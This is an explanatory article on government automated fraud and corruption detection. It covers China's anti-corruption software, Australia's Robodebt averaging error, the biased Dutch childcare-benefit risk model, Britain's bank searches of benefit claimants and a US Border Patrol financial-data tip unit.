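The people who control the investigators also have political duties. The central commission's head, Li Xi, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the country. In an August 2026 communiqué, the commission told inspectors to uphold Xi Jinping's position at the core of the party and to strengthen "political supervision". Cowhig comments that the software's effect always depends on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal.

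### What a flagged official can contest

Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told 吕 that an alert from an AI program is a lead and not legal evidence, so investigators must prove the case from payments, documents and testimony. This protects officials from being convicted on a program's score alone. It also means that an official may never learn of the score or get a chance to challenge it, even if it came from a mistaken match and led investigators to search everything else he had done.

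Under China's Supervision Law, investigators can hold a suspect in *liuzhi* for months without access to a lawyer. The suspect can have a lawyer if prosecutors bring charges, but by then the supervision commission has finished its investigation. Investigators in the Chongqing property campaign put 19 people in *liuzhi*. Someone who disputes a punishment can ask the commission that imposed it for a review, then appeal to the commission one level up.

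The commissions also investigate their own staff. In the first half of 2026 they received about 15,500 reports about employees, opened cases against 1,685 staff members and sent 138 to the judicial authorities, according to 中央纪委国家监委 (2026), the two central commissions. Inspectors can therefore be punished, but the same organisation still decides whether to investigate them.

### Can outsiders recognise selective enforcement?

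Enforcement is selective when investigators pursue some offenders and spare others for political reasons, even if all the charges are true. In the following invented example, a province has two political factions of equal size, and everyone punished is guilty.

| | Selective investigators | Honest investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt officials in faction A | 50 | 40 |
| Corrupt officials in faction B | 50 | 10 |
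| Punished in faction A | 40 | 40 |
| Punished in faction B | 10 | 10 |

Newspapers would report the same 50 punishments in both cases. Only someone who knew about the 50 corrupt officials whom the selective investigators ignored could tell the difference. The alerts might identify those officials, but the commissions don't publish alerts they decide not to pursue.

The commissions opened 538,000 cases in the first half of 2026 and punished 412,000 people, 74 of them at provincial or ministerial rank or above, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026). The scale makes it unlikely that the whole campaign is a purge of rivals, since few low-level officials threaten national leaders, but the totals don't show how the authorities chose the 74. Kam notes that several former ministers were accused of political disloyalty as well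 as corruption, which makes the motives even harder to separate. ChinaFile's *Visualizing China’s Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018) tracked more than 2,000 targets, but it relied on official announcements, so it could include only people the authorities had chosen to name.

Software could reduce favouritism within the state. If a county inspector ignores an alert about a friend, the alert may remain in a central database, where a superior can find it. But the database also gives the superior a list of officials with unexplained payments, and he can investigate them at once or leave them alone for as long as they are useful to him.

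Outsiders could begin to test whether the commissions investigate selectively if the commissions published the number of alerts for each rank and department and the share they investigated. Even then, someone could have left favoured offices out of the data or written rules that miss the methods those offices use. Brazil's audit lottery is a stronger safeguard because it selects towns at random. A similar lottery in China would need auditors who don't answer to the commissions.

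## False fraud accusations in Australia and the Netherlands

Unlike China, which uses software to search for officials who steal, Australia and the Netherlands used automated analysis on people who received benefits. Both governments then demanded money from many who owed little or nothing. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, applied a fixed rule and did not use AI. The Dutch tax office used a trained classifier to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check.

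### How averaging invents an income

Australian law sets benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each two-week period, and the more they earned, the less they receive. Tax records show only the total an employer paid someone over a period that is often the whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

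For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She would correctly report that she earned nothing while on benefits.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the benefits office | none needed | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
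| Income she appears to have hidden | none | A$1,000 |

She appears to have hidden A$13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefits. Under simplified rates, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$100, so her calculated debt is 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The system could automatically add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

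A dishonest claimant can have the same tax record. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefits, reports none of it, and neither works nor claims benefits for the rest of the year. His employer also reports A$26,000, which again averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Because the two yearly totals are identical, the rule can't distinguish between the two people. It charges each of them A$5,850 before penalties, although the man should repay all A$7,150 of his benefits.

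Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period, but people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have such steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

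The inquiry's report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes the software as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was not technically an AI system. A more sophisticated program using the same yearly totals would have had the same problem.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

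The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry, staff at that time reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay details. The discrepancy only indicated a possible debt, and the officer had to establish whether there was one.

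Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as in earlier reviews. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and much of that saving depended on not using compliance officers. After the online version launched fully in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission pointed out that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. The department was therefore extending its search to weaker cases while removing the officers who could reject them.

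Recipients now had to disprove the tax figure. The department asked for details of pay from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. People who cooperated could still end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it.

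Many others never responded, and the system averaged their income too. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Former recipients had often moved house or stopped checking their online accounts.

Suppose that 1,000 people get a letter, that 200 of them owe money, and that people who owe money and people who don't are equally likely to respond. If 600 don't respond and averaging gives each of them a debt, 480 of those debts are false. Failing to respond is evidence that someone owes money only if people who owe nothing are more likely to respond, and they can't respond to a letter sent to an old address. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those processed by the online system, had received debts based on averaging.

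### The legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging.

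The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the legal position had changed. He has rejected the findings against him.

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court case. Officials gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they supplied the 2014 advice but falsely explained that the process had since changed.

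### What the government took and what it paid back

Beach (2026), approving the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, writes that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

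Some people went without food or fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died.

The government agreed in November 2020 to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The Royal Commission later made thousands of internal documents public. Two claimants then tried to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

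In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administering the payments. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He thought the case against the officials had grown stronger by 2017, but because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any of them committed misfeasance in public office, as alleged.

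SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The scheme was meant to save money, but the government repaid everything it had collected under these debts, and the settlements cost it up to A$660 million.

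About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation, fewer than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. People who paid such a debt can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Most others must show a loss to get A$1,000. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. One objector told the court that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, so they had no records to prove the harm.

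Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the payouts from tax and benefit deductions, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that victims would be paid before the end of 2026, but the court heard that the last fixed payments should arrive by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

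### The Dutch risk model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to a 2020 report by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax office pays this benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the amount later, so many parents have to repay some of it even if they have done nothing wrong.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff checked those with high scores. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Its inputs included household details, such as income, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An incorrect application is not necessarily fraudulent, because a parent may have misjudged next year's working hours.

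Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model. Amnesty calls it semi-automated because a person made the decision after the software had selected the case. The model was also a black box to staff, who received a file with a high score but no explanation of what had raised it.

The Dutch parliament's finance committee noted in questions to the government that the data protection authority had found three breaches of privacy law (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2020). The tax office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said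 the tax office had misled investigators several times.

The right to childcare benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, not on citizenship. The tax office therefore didn't need to know an applicant's nationality to assess the risk, and could have checked residence directly. This reasoning, which the regulator set out in *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, applies even if foreign citizens' applications contained more errors, as the tax office might have argued in defence of the model.

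The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021, according to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Ministerie van Financiën's *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (2026) describes a separate tax risk tool whose spreadsheets also used nationality, along with postcode. Even without nationality, a model can discriminate through postcode if people of one background tend to live in the same area.

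### What happened after a Dutch check

Between 2004 and 2019, thousands of families lost their childcare benefit and had to repay what they had received, sometimes because of a mistake as small as an unsigned form. Some had to sell their homes and possessions after officials refused them access to debt restructuring, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The risk-scoring model can't have caused the cases from before 2013. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents, without using a risk score, because they used the same childcare agency.

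A hypothetical example separates the effect of the selection from the effect of the repayment rule. Each applicant has received €10,000. In both groups, 5% of applicants have made a mistake worth €300, and 5% of checks find one.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Selected for a check | 500 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes found | 25 | 100 |
| Total repaid if parents repay only the mistake | €7,500 | €30,000 |
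| Total repaid if parents repay everything | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |

Both groups are equally careful, but biased selection makes the second group four times as likely as the first to face a demand. The repayment rule makes every demand 33 times as large. Fair selection under the same rule would have made the families facing demands a more representative mix, but each would still have owed €10,000 for a €300 mistake.

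A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers and the tax office. It also criticised parliament for passing such a strict law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Robodebt had a different cause from the Dutch accusations. Income averaging applied the same false inference to everyone with a discrepancy, whatever their background, so a test for discrimination would not have fixed it. To discover the mistake, someone had to work through a few cases like that of the woman who lost her job. In the Netherlands, checking individual cases would have shown that some applications really did contain errors. The Dutch system needed tests of whether the model selected some groups more often without good reason and whether the penalty fitted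 the mistake.

### Dutch compensation

The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim, and more to those who had lost more. By October 2026 the budget for the whole programme was approaching €12 billion, and thousands of objections were still undecided, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

The government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), states that officials have finished almost all the full assessments of parents' cases, which are the first stage. The delays are now in compensation for additional losses. Parents can tell their story to SGH, an independent foundation that works out the damage, or list their losses themselves on a government website. They can get an offer through the website within a month, and SGH takes about three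 times as long, but four in five parents choose SGH.

SGH finishes about 300 cases a month but would need to finish at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In October 2026, the government sent parliament a bill with clearer deadlines and equal support for parents living abroad, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

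The Dutch government has also compensated people who were not victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Payments of €30,000 or more each would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry won't ask for the money back.

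The Dutch compensation programme makes generous payments and requires little proof, so it reaches more victims but also pays many people who weren't harmed. Australia pays less, and its requirements to register and sometimes prove a loss will exclude some victims. The Dutch government had good reason not to demand much proof from parents after wrongly accusing so many of them, but it could have checked its own records more carefully before paying.

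The cost may still rise. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. On 3 December 2026, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, all members of parliament, asked the government about the ruling.

### How flags became debts

Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt instead made people disprove the debt, though they had often lost the evidence or didn't know that anyone wanted it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Without that explanation, a person couldn't point out that the calculation spread six months' wages over a year.

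Dutch parents had to prove that they had paid for all the childcare they claimed, including their own share. If a receipt or signature was missing, the tax office could treat the whole claim as unproven, often without telling the parent what was wrong. It was reasonable to ask for receipts when the government was paying for childcare, but unjust to conclude from one missing document that a parent was entitled to nothing.

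People who defend such rules argue that a benefits office can't interview every claimant and that honest people can get their own records most easily. That can justify asking the claimant first. But if the answer is missing or incomplete, the office can ask the employer or the childcare centre. Australia's compliance officers used to do this and had legal powers to obtain the information.

### Why human review failed

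In the online version of Robodebt, a person rarely looked at a case before the debt notice went out. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). When many people complained, the department hired temporary staff who, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, lacked the necessary knowledge. Britain's tax authority also relied on temporary staff for its travel-data checks.

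People who appealed could win, and Beach refers to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. But the department could accept each loss and continue to average everyone else's income, and the winning claimant had no way to stop it. Later claimants were unlikely to learn of these decisions because there was no accessible system for publishing them.

People were involved in the Dutch process from the start, but they couldn't judge whether the model had chosen a case for a good reason. Once they found a mistake, the rules pushed them towards demanding full repayment. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that interpretation of the rules for years. DutchNews reports that critics later said the court had also failed to notice how many of the affected people had dual nationality.

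Adding a human reviewer to either process would therefore not have been enough. A reviewer needs to know why the software flagged a case and have time to get the missing evidence. The reviewer also needs the authority to drop the case, or reduce the demand to match the size of the mistake, before anyone stops a payment.

### What the inquiries changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected by these decisions should have a clear way to get a review, that departments should explain their systems in plain language, and that independent experts should be able to see the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed that an official body audit automated systems for fairness and bias. It further recommended restoring a six-year limit on collecting benefit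 debts, requiring departments to help the Ombudsman, and publishing important tribunal decisions.

Services Australia, the renamed benefits agency, says that the government accepted all 56 recommendations fully or in principle. The two main recommendations on automation were only to "consider" a new law and a new body, so accepting them did not commit the government to creating either. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government was considering them. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily complained that "nothing has changed" on either proposal. It also described newer automated assessments in which a reviewer who disagrees with the result can only order another assessment by the same system.

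Australia has replaced its appeals tribunal and revived a council that oversees administrative law. Legal scholar Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. The pressure to find savings was probably one of these causes in Robodebt. Appeals help people with false debts but don't stop a minister from promising A$1.7 billion in savings before anyone has tested the calculation.

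In the Netherlands, the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing interpretation in October 2019, so the tax office could demand an amount in proportion to the mistake. This removed the most damaging part of the process without changing the software. The government has since set up a public register of algorithms. Its lawyers have also advised that using a computer to select people for a check may count as an automated decision under EU privacy law. If so, the state would need a specific legal basis for many systems that it has treated as mere aids to its staff.

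### Claimants are not ministers

Robodebt and the Dutch system pursued people who depended on the state for income or help with childcare. Neither case provides evidence about how well software detects bribery. A minister usually has a lawyer and may have a legal duty to declare assets, so it is fairer to ask him how he paid for a villa than to ask a former waitress for five-year-old payslips. A rule that requires officials to keep records and explain unusual wealth can be reasonable if they know about it when they take office, but a court should still require proof of a crime before it punishes an official.

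The averaging error could easily occur in corruption work. Suppose an official earns €40,000 a year, sells an inherited flat for €200,000 in March and buys a house for €190,000 in June. A program that compares the purchase with his yearly salary will flag him because his salary couldn't have paid for the house. Without the date and price of the earlier sale, the program can't detect that the money came from a legitimate source. A reporter or investigator shouldn't treat his failure to answer one email as confirmation of wrongdoing.

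People connected to an official under investigation, or mistaken for him, are the ones in a corruption search who most resemble benefit claimants. His sister, a small supplier or a bank customer who shares his name may have no public power, no lawyer and no idea why a bank has closed their account. They need the protections that Robodebt's targets lacked, even when the official is guilty.

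## Bank account checks on benefit claimants in Britain

In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began ordering banks to look for customers who receive benefits but may have too much money or spend too much time abroad to qualify. The power comes from the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, which became law in December 2025. The banks check real balances, unlike Robodebt, which guessed people's fortnightly income from a yearly total. But they check the accounts of everyone who receives the benefit, including people DWP has no reason to suspect, which makes the scheme a form of bulk financial surveillance.

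The checks can cover three benefits. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, Pension Credit tops up the income of poorer pensioners, and Employment and Support Allowance goes to people whose illness or disability limits their work.

### From the notice to a decision

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) starts by sending a bank an eligibility verification notice, a legal demand for information about accounts that meet certain criteria. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) requires officials, before sending a notice, to record why the request is necessary and proportionate and how it respects the right to private life. A senior civil servant must then approve it.

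The notice describes what to search for but can't name anyone, because the Act forbids DWP to give the bank personal data. The main published example is savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. The bank finds every account that receives Universal Credit, adds the balances of the customer's other current, savings and investment accounts, and checks whether the total exceeds the limit. It ignores business accounts, credit cards and accounts outside the United Kingdom. DWP can use one notice to require a single search or regular searches for up to a year.

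For each match, the bank sends DWP the customer's name and date of birth, the account details and an explanation of how the accounts met the criterion. DWP can also ask when the accounts most recently began to meet it. The bank must not send anything about customers who don't match, or any statements, transactions or sensitive data such as a customer's religion, although it may confirm that the customer receives the benefit. A bank that ignores a notice can be fined up to £1,000 and then up to £40 a day. DWP can ask a tribunal to raise the daily fine.

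DWP then looks for the customer in its own records. If it finds a claim, staff compare the bank's information with what the claimant has declared and decide whether to ask questions, ideally within a month. DWP won't tell people every time a bank reports them. If it contacts a claimant, though, it will explain what information prompted the contact. Staff may correct the payment or, if they suspect fraud, open an investigation under older powers. A claimant who disagrees with a decision can ask DWP to reconsider it, normally within one month.

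### Does the search need AI?

A bank can do these checks with a fixed rule. Its computers only have to recognise a benefit payment, add up some balances and compare the total with £16,000. They can also count consecutive days of foreign use, but time abroad is harder to establish because the bank has to infer it from where the account is used. If a husband took his wife's card on a long trip, it could look as if she had gone too.

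DWP promises that "No decisions about benefit entitlement will be made automatically on this information alone" and that its staff will decide whether to open an enquiry. Under these promises, DWP could still use software to rank the matches before anyone reads them. The Act requires officials to consider other relevant information they hold before they suspend or change a benefit, but the code cites no provision of the Act for the wider promise that a person will make every decision.

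### Correct matches that mislead

Suppose that a bank searches for Universal Credit accounts with more than £16,000 and finds these four customers. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Total the bank finds | Savings that count | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant with undeclared savings | £20,000 | £20,000 | Stop the benefit |
| Claimant with a compensation payment | £32,000 | £2,000 | Keep paying |
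| Claimant who shares an account with her father | £18,000 | £3,000 | Keep paying |
| Woman who receives her brother's benefit for him | £40,000 | None | Delete the record |

All four balances are correct, but the second customer's total includes £30,000 in compensation that the benefit rules disregard. In the third case, £15,000 belongs to the father, who added his daughter to his account so she could pay his bills. The fourth customer manages her brother's claim as his appointee, and her own savings don't affect his entitlement. DWP should notice that her name doesn't match the claimant's and destroy her data. Banks may also report private landlords who receive a tenant's housing payments in a personal account.

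DWP can't distinguish the first three customers using only the bank's answer. Bank statements might show the compensation arriving or the father's pension going into the shared account, but the bank isn't allowed to send them. The ban on sharing transaction data protects claimants' privacy, but it also denies officials evidence that could clear a claimant. DWP says it will identify claims with known disregards, which helps only if the claimant has already reported the compensation. Otherwise he has to find the paperwork himself.

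Joint accounts widen the search further. If a woman's Universal Credit goes into an account she shares with her sister, the bank doesn't know which of them is the claimant. If their accounts match the criterion, the bank has to report every account that either sister holds there. DWP could then receive details of the other sister's savings, even if she has never claimed a benefit.

Suppose banks search a million claims, 2% of which involve countable savings over the limit, and 1% of the others have a large balance with an innocent explanation. The banks would report 20,000 people correctly and 9,800 misleadingly, a precision of 67%. Few systems that screen for money laundering come close to that, because a high balance is much stronger evidence of excess savings than an unusual payment is of a crime. But DWP would still have to clear nearly 10,000 households.

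The search also misses some people because each bank examines only its own records. Neither bank flags a claimant who has £10,000 at each of two banks. Someone who receives the benefit at one bank and keeps £50,000 at another is outside the search. The checks should therefore be better at finding people who forgot to report their savings, or misunderstood the rules, than at finding people who planned to hide them.

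### The expected savings

DWP puts benefit overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25 and some £45 billion over about five years since the pandemic. These totals include fraud and honest mistakes of every kind, many of them unrelated to savings or travel, and cover years with unusually high losses. According to the *Welfare trends report* (2026) by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, fraud and error rates rose sharply in the pandemic, probably mainly because DWP had temporarily relaxed its checks. By 2025–26 the rates were back near their earlier level, and the OBR expects them to keep falling, which would leave less fraud and error for the bank checks to detect.

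The expected saving is £1.2 billion over five years, according to a question from the Conservative MP Andrew Snowden in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) written answers. He asked how DWP had calculated the figure. DWP didn't dispute it and referred him to the law's impact assessment for the method. The saving would average £240 million a year, or 2.5% of the overpayments in 2024–25. DWP also has to pay staff to follow up the matches, and banks have to run the searches.

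DWP told Snowden that it couldn't divide the £1.2 billion in savings into fraud, claimants' mistakes and its own mistakes. Some of the savings may come from correcting overpayments that DWP caused, so the figure is not an estimate of how much the checks will recover from fraudulent claimants.

The Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) estimated that new ways for Universal Credit applicants to verify their savings and self-employed income would save £200 million in 2029–30. Civil Service World's report on the announcement, *Spring Statement*, attributed this saving to the bank checks in the bill. But the Treasury's estimate was for a separate plan to check people who had not yet received the benefit, whereas the bill's notices require banks to search accounts that already receive it.

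### What is happening in late 2026

DWP consulted on its draft code until 27 February 2026, according to the consumer group Which?, and published the final version on 14 May. It had issued the first notice by 2 November, according to UK Parliament records, but refused to say when or to which bank. It argued that these details could help fraudsters avoid the checks and might harm the commercial interests of the banks involved.

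The scheme is in what DWP calls a "test and learn" period with a small number of institutions. Officials are using it to refine the criteria, reduce false positives and work out how many staff they need to handle the matches. They are also acting on the information they receive, so a mistake during the test can affect claimants. DWP expects eventually to cover nearly everyone on the three benefits, but in its November answers it gave no date for this and no results from the test.

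On 9 November, newspapers reported that the finance minister, John Healey, had dropped a plan to inspect benefit claimants' savings. Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, wrote that it would have let officials see the savings of applicants for Universal Credit. Jeffery (2026), in *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*, wrote that Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, had proposed it. Both descriptions fit the 2025 plan for applicants better than the bank notices. DWP told Parliament the same day that the bank checks were still being tested, so Healey had apparently not cancelled them.

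### Objections and the government's replies

The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, opposed the checks before they became law. Its *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Briefing for MPs* (2025) argued that banks would put low-income families under surveillance "simply because they are benefit recipients". Steve Jones, from a community group in Chesterfield, told the magazine Big Issue that access to bank accounts was "a total over reach in state and bank powers".

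The government replied that DWP would have no access to anyone's account and wouldn't see how people spent their money. The ban on transaction data is a real limit that supports this claim. DWP also argues that it needs the information. It can check wages against tax records, but it has no comparable, timely source for savings or time abroad.

Neither reply answers CPAG's main complaint, because the bank still searches the accounts of claimants whom nobody suspects. The Act makes this unavoidable. DWP can't name a suspicious claimant in a notice, so the bank has to search every account that receives the benefit. This rule keeps personal data away from banks but makes the search much wider. A supporter could fairly reply that Universal Credit has a savings limit and that claimants accept some checking of their savings in return for the money. That argument is weaker for the sister, the appointee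 and the landlord, who haven't asked for money for themselves.

CPAG also warned that more families who had done nothing wrong would face fraud investigations, and that suspending or wrongly reducing their benefits could leave them destitute. DWP replies that a match doesn't imply guilt and that its staff will consider other information before they act. But the Act requires them to consider only information that DWP already holds. If a man never reported his compensation, DWP's records won't explain his balance, and that requirement alone doesn't oblige officials to hear from him before they suspend his payments. DWP could solve this by promising in the code to wait for a reply, as HMRC now does with Child Benefit claimants.

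A claimant's unexplained savings might look suspicious enough for a bank to report. The Act changed money-laundering law so that a bank commits no offence by not reporting a suspicion that comes solely from carrying out a DWP search. Without this exemption, a claimant's compensation payment could have led to a suspicious activity report and eventually a closed account.

### Who can challenge a search

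A bank can ask DWP to review a notice or appeal to a tribunal on the grounds that the notice breaks the Act, went to the wrong kind of company or is too onerous. The code offers no such appeal to the customers whose accounts the bank searches, but they can complain to DWP or the data protection regulator, and claimants can contest a later decision about their benefit.

An independent reviewer will report every year on whether DWP and the banks have followed the law and whether the checks have helped to find incorrect payments. DWP has to publish the reports and present them to Parliament. While the bill was in Parliament, the government added a duty to give the reviewer relevant information, according to the debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. But the reviewer won't have unrestricted access to DWP's systems and will look at each year's searches after they have happened. Britain's rules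 are much more specific than the Italian law that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against in 2026, but no judge or outside body has to approve a notice before the bank starts searching.

### What could change without a new Act

Some of the limits are much easier to loosen than others.

| Change | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Report savings from £6,000 instead of £16,000 | A new or amended notice |
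| Search for another sign that a claimant may not qualify | A new or amended notice |
| Drop the promise that staff make every decision | A revised code, after a public consultation |
| Add another benefit | Regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament |
| Add other kinds of financial company | Regulations |
| Add the State Pension | A new Act |
| Collect transactions from banks under this power | A new Act |

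The limits in the last two rows give claimants the strongest protection. The promise about staff is weaker because breaching the code doesn't in itself make DWP liable in court, although data protection law would still restrict automated decisions. Adding a benefit requires a vote on regulations, which MPs can normally accept or reject but not amend.

DWP can already use a match beyond the three benefits. If officials conclude from a match that someone isn't entitled to Pension Credit, they can tell the local council that pays the same person Housing Benefit. The rules therefore restrict which accounts a bank may search more than they restrict what DWP may do with the result.

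Lowering the savings threshold would affect many people and would not need a vote. Claimants may legally have between £6,000 and £16,000 in savings, and DWP reduces their Universal Credit accordingly. If banks searched from £6,000, they would find some claimants who had declared too little, but they would also report people who had declared all their savings. The public might not learn of the change for some time. When Snowden asked which benefits the first notice covered, DWP listed the three that the law allows and withheld the details. The independent reviewer may therefore be the first person outside the government and the banks to learn what the banks are searching for.

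## US government use of Americans' financial data

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was using financial records to help choose which drivers the police should stop. Americans learned of this only from the report, whereas Parliament set out Britain's bank searches in an Act before they began. The Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity and other data and pass tips to local police. Reporters found teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, around Spokane near the Canadian border and Laredo near the Mexican one. CBP would not say whether others exist.

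### A stop in Montana

In May 2026 Kyle Olson was driving across Montana from California to his home in Wisconsin with cannabis edibles, cuttings and hash oil in the car. He told 404 Media that he got the products from the licensed Californian farm where he worked, according to *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions* (Landymore, 2026).

Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team, looked Olson up in what he called "law enforcement-sensitive databases" and wrote that the information suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that Phelps also reviewed Olson's arrests and criminal history. He then contacted Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol. According to Beck's note of the call, quoted in The New Republic's *Secret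 DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, Phelps had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking".

The Highway Patrol stopped Olson for an obstructed licence plate. A tinted cover and a luggage rack partly hid it, according to *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026). Officers made him get out, had his blood tested and charged him with driving under the influence. Prosecutors later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. When Olson's case reached court, he received the document in which Phelps explained the tip, and he gave it to 404 Media. By September no outlet had reported the outcome of the charges.

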